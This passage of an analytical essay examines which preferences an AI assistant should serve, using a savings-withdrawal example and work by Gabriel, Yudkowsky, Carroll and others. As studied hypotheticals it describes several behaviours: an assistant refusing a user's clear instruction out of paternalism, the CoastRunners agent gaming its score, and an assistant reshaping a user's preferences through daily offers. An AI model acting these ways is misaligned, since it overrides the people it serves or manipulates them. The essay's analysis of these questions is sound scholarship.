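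In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall (2006) argues that we often know how ideal observers would react, even though many theories describe them as omniscient. This is plausible for easy cases, because we don't need to be omniscient to work out that an impartial observer would object to a surgeon taking a bribe for a kidney. It is less plausible for whether having dependents or a record of violent crime should affect who gets a kidney, since Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's survey participants disagreed about both.

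The kidney surveys don't settle these harder cases, because neither Freedman and colleagues nor Keswani and colleagues varied how much their participants knew. Their results therefore can't show how information would change anyone's judgment. The case for idealised preferences needs that evidence, because without it a model may predict people's current choices and still be wrong about what they would think if better informed.

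### Giving people the facts and a chance to object

A corrected preference becomes better informed only if the method gives the person the relevant information and lets them accept or reject the correction. An assistant could tell the smoker that it had treated his evening cigarettes as lapses, that his cough probably comes from the damp, and that smoking is worse for his lungs than he thinks. He might agree, or he might say that the evening cigarette is the best part of his day and not a lapse.

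If he rejects the correction, the assistant should reconsider both its model of his craving and its conclusion about cigarettes. His reply provides a normative assumption that would otherwise have to come from the programmers. The reply could be biased, as his expressions of regret could be, but he would at least have given it after seeing the facts and the proposed correction.

Information matters even for people with a personal stake in the decision. *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*, a study of British patients, found that they knew about some of the issues but could not make well-informed judgments about policies without complete information. The study suggests that telling patients more about the system could help them feel more confident in their opinions about how to improve it.

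A chance to object may catch slips, but it may achieve little else if people have nothing new to consider. In the second experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 82 people made the same kidney choices in up to ten sessions. After each choice, a window told them which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials with the repeated pairs of patients, yet on the three controversial pairs they departed from their own most common choice 12–14% of the time.

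Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the information from ordinary inconsistency. If 25% of people changed their answers after reading new facts, but 15% of a similar group did so without reading them, the facts would account for about 10 percentage points. With a single person, an assistant could ask the same question several times before giving the information and several times after. It should also present the case against the correction, since the experiments on Allais's choices found that people's choices can shift in either direction depending on which argument they read.

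These steps would improve people's beliefs and show whether they endorse the correction, but they can't replace experience. The smoker could try a month without cigarettes, though he might spend most of it in withdrawal and learn little about what later years would be like. Jayamma could hear about better work and still have no way to get it. If the kiln let women do that work, she could try it and compare the two jobs from experience.

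## Which preferences should an AI system serve?

An assistant that handles dozens of small requests a day has to carry out most of them without explaining its corrections and inviting objections. It therefore needs a default for cases where a person's request conflicts with what she usually does, or with what she would want if she knew more. Gabriel distinguishes six possible aims for an AI system: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

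Suppose Nadia is saving for a nursing course. In January she told her assistant to move $400 a month into a savings account and to stop her from spending it. Late one night in May, she asks it to take out $900 for a week away with friends. She has made withdrawals in three of the past four months. She has forgotten that the bank pays a $250 bonus if she leaves the account alone until July, and she has no other money for emergencies.

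| What the assistant aims at | What it does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Moves the $900 at once |
| Intentions | Secures her place on the trip, using a small deposit from her current account if that is enough |
| Revealed preferences | Moves the money, and perhaps lowers the monthly transfer because she keeps taking it back |
| Informed preferences | Allows for the bonus, and waits until July if she would have wanted that |
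| Interests | Protects her emergency fund, unless a week with friends would do her more good |
| Values | Leaves the decision to her if the money is all hers, but not if half of it belongs to her sister |

Even an assistant that simply follows instructions has to choose between Nadia's January instruction and her May request. She couldn't bind herself in advance if it always obeyed her latest order, or change her mind if it always obeyed her earliest. A program that models temptation would give more weight to the January instruction, but if she has since given up on nursing, the May request is the better guide.

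For most requests, the choice of target makes no difference. If Nadia asks the assistant to pay her electricity bill, she means what she says, she pays it every month, and paying it is good for her. Behaviour, stated wishes and regret also usually agree, because people tend to avoid and complain about things they regret.

People's behaviour, stated wishes and later feelings tend to agree only in familiar circumstances. An assistant that could earn enough to pay for any whim, or offer agreeable company at any hour, would put people in situations where all three might conflict. We couldn't then settle the conflict by asking which one is accurate, because we trusted each partly because it agreed with the others. Choosing between them would require a theory of what a person's values are.

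### Why Gabriel does not stop at informed preferences

Gabriel objects to instructions because a system may take them too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI system trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions avoid this problem, but they can be misinformed or harmful, and people can't form one for every decision a fast system makes. A system can observe revealed preferences without asking people, but some of them come from addiction or malice, and they provide little information about rare situations such as emergencies.

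Informed preferences avoid many of these errors, but a fully informed person can still have harmful aims. One remedy is a stricter idea of rationality that rules out worthless or cruel ends. Gabriel doubts that it would help, because philosophers disagree about whether ends can be rational or irrational at all, and those who believe they can don't agree on which ends rationality requires. He finds more agreement about well-being, which most people think includes health, security, education and relationships.

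Serving people's interests isn't enough either, because stealing may be in someone's interest, and a whole society might benefit from punishing an innocent scapegoat. Gabriel therefore favours principles that combine several targets, such as John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to do as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Since people disagree about morality, Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles they could all accept as fair, rather than to identify the true moral theory and program it into a machine.

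Many of these reasons concern other people, but Nadia's withdrawal affects nobody else. Fair principles might leave the decision to her, but the assistant would still have to work out whether that means the decision she made in January, the one she made in May, or the one she would make if she remembered the bonus.

### Doing what people ask

*Paternalism* means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. An assistant that refuses to move Nadia's money may be mistaken, and even if it is right, the refusal is insulting because it treats her as unfit to manage her money.

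*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. But its performance suffers if it has the wrong model of how rational she is or what she cares about.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that in 20 out of 100 months Nadia would be glad to have dipped into her savings, and in the other 80 she would regret it. She asks for money in 90% of the good months and 30% of the bad ones. She would therefore be glad of 18 requests and regret 24, so an assistant that always refuses does better than one that always obeys.

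If Nadia is more disciplined than the assistant thinks and asks in only 10% of the bad months, she makes 18 good requests and 8 bad ones. The assistant, still relying on the old figures, refuses all 26 and is wrong about 18 of them. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

Refusing also makes the assistant's mistake harder to discover. Nadia never takes the trips, so the assistant never learns that she would have been glad of them, and its model may treat her protests as more evidence of temptation. If a bank clerk turned her down, she could ask for a reason and appeal to the manager, but a number that a program has inferred from her behaviour is much harder to dispute.

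But Nadia asked the assistant to stop her. Holding her to a limit she set is easier to defend than imposing one. Most participants in the digital addiction experiment chose to restrict their own phone use when they could. Nadia could also decide in advance how to lift the limit, for example by asking again the next morning. Waiting overnight would filter out some impulses with little inconvenience and still let her change her mind.

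In *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment*, Horter and colleagues imagine someone who comes home and tells a robot carrying heavy groceries to "Just toss it wherever". The speaker presumably wants the robot to put the bag down, not throw it. Evidence about what people want in such cases is limited, but the paper cites a study from the 2026 conference on human-robot interaction (HRI) that found people sometimes prefer a machine to follow the intent behind their words instead of the literal meaning.

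This supports following intentions over instructions, but gives little support for overriding an intention. The owner of the groceries would agree at once that she hadn't meant the robot to throw them, whereas Nadia did mean to take out $900.

### Looking past the impulse

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explain how giving people what they choose can harm them. They model a user with an impulsive side and a deliberate side. A platform can measure how long she stays, but not which side made her stay.

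This simplified example uses invented numbers. Nadia opens a video feed to watch one clip, which is worth 3 to her. On a calm feed, she stops after that clip. On a more compelling feed, after each clip she has a 90% chance of watching another on impulse, so she watches ten on average. Each extra clip reduces the value of her visit by 0.2 because of the lost time, so her visit is worth 3 − (9 × 0.2) = 1.2 on average.

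The compelling feed gets ten times as many views but gives her less than half the benefit. She may still come back every day, because a benefit of 1.2 is better than none, so return visits wouldn't reveal the problem either. A system that learned from her behaviour would infer that she strongly prefers the compelling feed. The study of Twitter's algorithm found a similar gap between what users engaged with and what they said they wanted.

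Defenders of expressed wishes can object that whoever corrects for impulses may have interests of their own. A bank that profits from deposits could classify every withdrawal as impulsive. The danger is serious, but leaving impulses uncorrected also benefits someone, such as the owner of a compelling feed. Users would be safer if they could see the correction and switch it off.

The argument for correction is also stronger for the video feed than for the savings account. When a recommender picks the next clip, Nadia hasn't asked for anything in particular, so a calmer choice doesn't override any instruction. But she has explicitly asked for the $900. An assistant could therefore reasonably correct for her impulses when choosing what to suggest, and still do what she asks when she gives a clear instruction.

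### Wishes after much longer reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a hypothetical AI far more powerful than any personal assistant. The AI would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those predicted wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky starts with a false belief like Beth's about the noodle shop. Someone who wants a diamond asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but a helper who knows it is in box B should give him box B. The full proposal extends this correction to what people would want after many years of learning and personal growth, and it covers everyone at once.

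Yudkowsky names three signs that the prediction has become a poor guide to action. *Spread* means the prediction is uncertain, *muddle* means the predicted wishes contradict one another, and *distance* measures how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person as she is now. If a much wiser Nadia would give up nursing to compose music, the distance might be very large, and an assistant that spent her savings on a piano would seem to her to be serving somebody else.

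As with the woman considering the convent, different ways of reflecting may lead to different wishes. Yudkowsky's answer is to act only where the predictions agree, but this could leave the AI with little to do. The predictions could also agree because of how the AI's designers set up the reflection. The imagined people might notice such faults and repair them, but if their values had slowly gone wrong, they might see nothing to repair. Yudkowsky later wrote that his proposal wasn't a goal for the first advanced AI anyone tried to build.

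### Norms for the role and reasons for the wish

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up preferences as the target because, they argue, preferences change too much over time and between contexts to guide a system with a broad job. They think learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. A program might learn how Nadia weighs the price of a flight against its departure time, but it is much less clear that she has a fixed rate of exchange between friendship and a career.

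They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate what this requires. Human professions offer a model. We expect a good financial adviser to explain what a withdrawal will cost, avoid hidden conflicts of interest, and usually carry out a client's lawful order. An assistant following these norms would remind Nadia about the bonus and then move the money if she still wanted it moved. It could do this without estimating how tempted she was.

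The difficulty is agreeing on the norms. A bank and a consumer group might disagree about whether a good assistant slows withdrawals down, and the bank may have more influence over the answer. Still, Nadia could read a published rule about withdrawals and campaign against it, which she couldn't do with a hidden estimate of her self-control. Even with agreed norms, a good assistant still has to learn her preferences, such as where she wants to go and how much she wants to spend.

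Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems and institutions to use a richer account of what people care about. (Gabriel is also a co-author, so these proposals aren't entirely independent.) A preference ranking can record that Nadia chose a trip over saving, but not why. She might value her friends, or feel pressure because all her colleagues have been away. *Thick models of value* would represent such reasons and distinguish values from addictions, fads and social pressure.

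Edelman and colleagues describe how social media loses this information. A user's wish for connection becomes an engagement score for the recommender, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. They add that correcting preferences doesn't solve the problem, because the corrections rest on outside judgments.

Thick models need outside judgments too. Somebody has to decide which wishes are values and which are fads, and that decision might exclude an unusual person's aim in life, such as counting blades of grass. Edelman and colleagues reply that their models constrain what can count as a value without settling which values anyone should hold.

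Representing a person's reasons has a practical advantage, because the person can correct them. If the assistant asks Nadia whether she is still saving for the nursing course, she might say that she dropped the idea in March. An estimate of her impatience would not have revealed that. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### When the system shapes the preference

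An assistant that Nadia talks to every day may change her preferences as well as learn them. Suppose it could send her holiday offers each morning until she cared much less about nursing and much more about travel. The invented scores below show how good her year would be according to her current preferences and according to those the offers would give her.

| | By her present preferences | By the preferences the offers would create |
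|---|---|---|
| No offers | 5 | 3 |
| Daily offers | 2 | 9 |

If the assistant's goal is for Nadia to be satisfied at the end of the year, it should send the offers, because they change her into someone who scores her year at 9. If its goal is to serve her present preferences, it should not send them. As with Elster's villagers, the satisfaction scores don't determine which set of preferences should count.

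In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as part of the world that an AI system's actions can change. Kanwal and Tran explain in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that Carroll and colleagues show common training methods favour different moments in a person's life. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences people had early on, RLHF favours their judgments after the interaction, and recommenders often favour immediate engagement.

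One cautious rule from Carroll and colleagues allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person might have. The offers fail because they score 2 by Nadia's present preferences, while doing nothing scores 5. But doing nothing always passes, so a system following this rule might rarely act. The rule could also forbid a tutor from teaching a reluctant pupil to love mathematics, if the pupil would currently rather be left alone.

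Kanwal and Tran regard influence as unavoidable and want to govern it. They propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

- It shouldn't create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term commitments.
- She should still approve of how things went when she looks back.
- It should change her preferences only within set limits.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
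- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open, for instance by making a refundable booking.

The requirement that she approve afterwards can't prevent manipulation by itself. Kanwal and Tran judge approval by the person's final preferences, and the offers would make Nadia approve of them. The limit on influence therefore matters most in this case. It compares her expected preferences with those she would have under a baseline, such as an assistant that sends no offers. If Δ(t) is the difference at time t, the limit requires

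Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

Suppose we measure Nadia's preferences by the share of her spare income she would like to spend on travel. If the offers raise that share above the baseline by 2 percentage points in the first month, 4 in the second and 6 in the third, the total is 12. This exceeds a budget B of 10, so the assistant would have to stop before the third month.

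Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far preferences are from the baseline at any moment. With δ at 5, Nadia's preferences would exceed the limit in the third month even though they had moved by a steady 2 points a month. A limit on speed would have to use how much the distance from the baseline grows from one month to the next.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline for comparison when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. If Jayamma's assistant were allowed to change her expectations only slightly, it would help to preserve the effects of the kiln's unfair rules. Allowing it more influence requires judging which changes would be improvements. The framework leaves that judgment to its users, and does not specify how to measure preferences or where to set the limits.

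Kanwal and Tran cite experiments as evidence that digital systems influence people. In one, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users, which changed the emotions they expressed in their posts. In another, people who left Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These results show that a platform can affect mood, attention and political attitudes, but they don't measure how far a conversational assistant can change someone's goals, which anyone setting B would need to know. Kanwal and Tran suggest that systems with little influence may need only simple models of preference, and that requirements should grow with a system's influence.

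### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules for language models combine several of these targets. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If a user's approach seems to conflict with their broader, long-term goals, the model should raise the concern respectfully and then normally accept the user's decision. A later instruction usually replaces an earlier one from the same user.

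In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what users want right now, the deeper goals behind their requests, and standards they haven't mentioned. It also asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being, without being paternalistic or encouraging reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Anthropic says Claude should generally favour their autonomy.

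Under either set of rules, an assistant would probably remind Nadia of her January plan, mention the bonus if it knew about it, and move the $900 if she still wanted it. OpenAI's rule about later instructions makes that outcome easier to justify but also makes it harder for her to bind herself in advance.

Edelman and colleagues class documents like these as "values-as-text" because they state values in ordinary language, which the model has to interpret. For example, Anthropic's phrase about what a user would endorse on reflection doesn't specify how long she should reflect or what she should know. It could mean whether Nadia would still want the trip the next morning or how she would feel about it in ten years, and the answers could differ.
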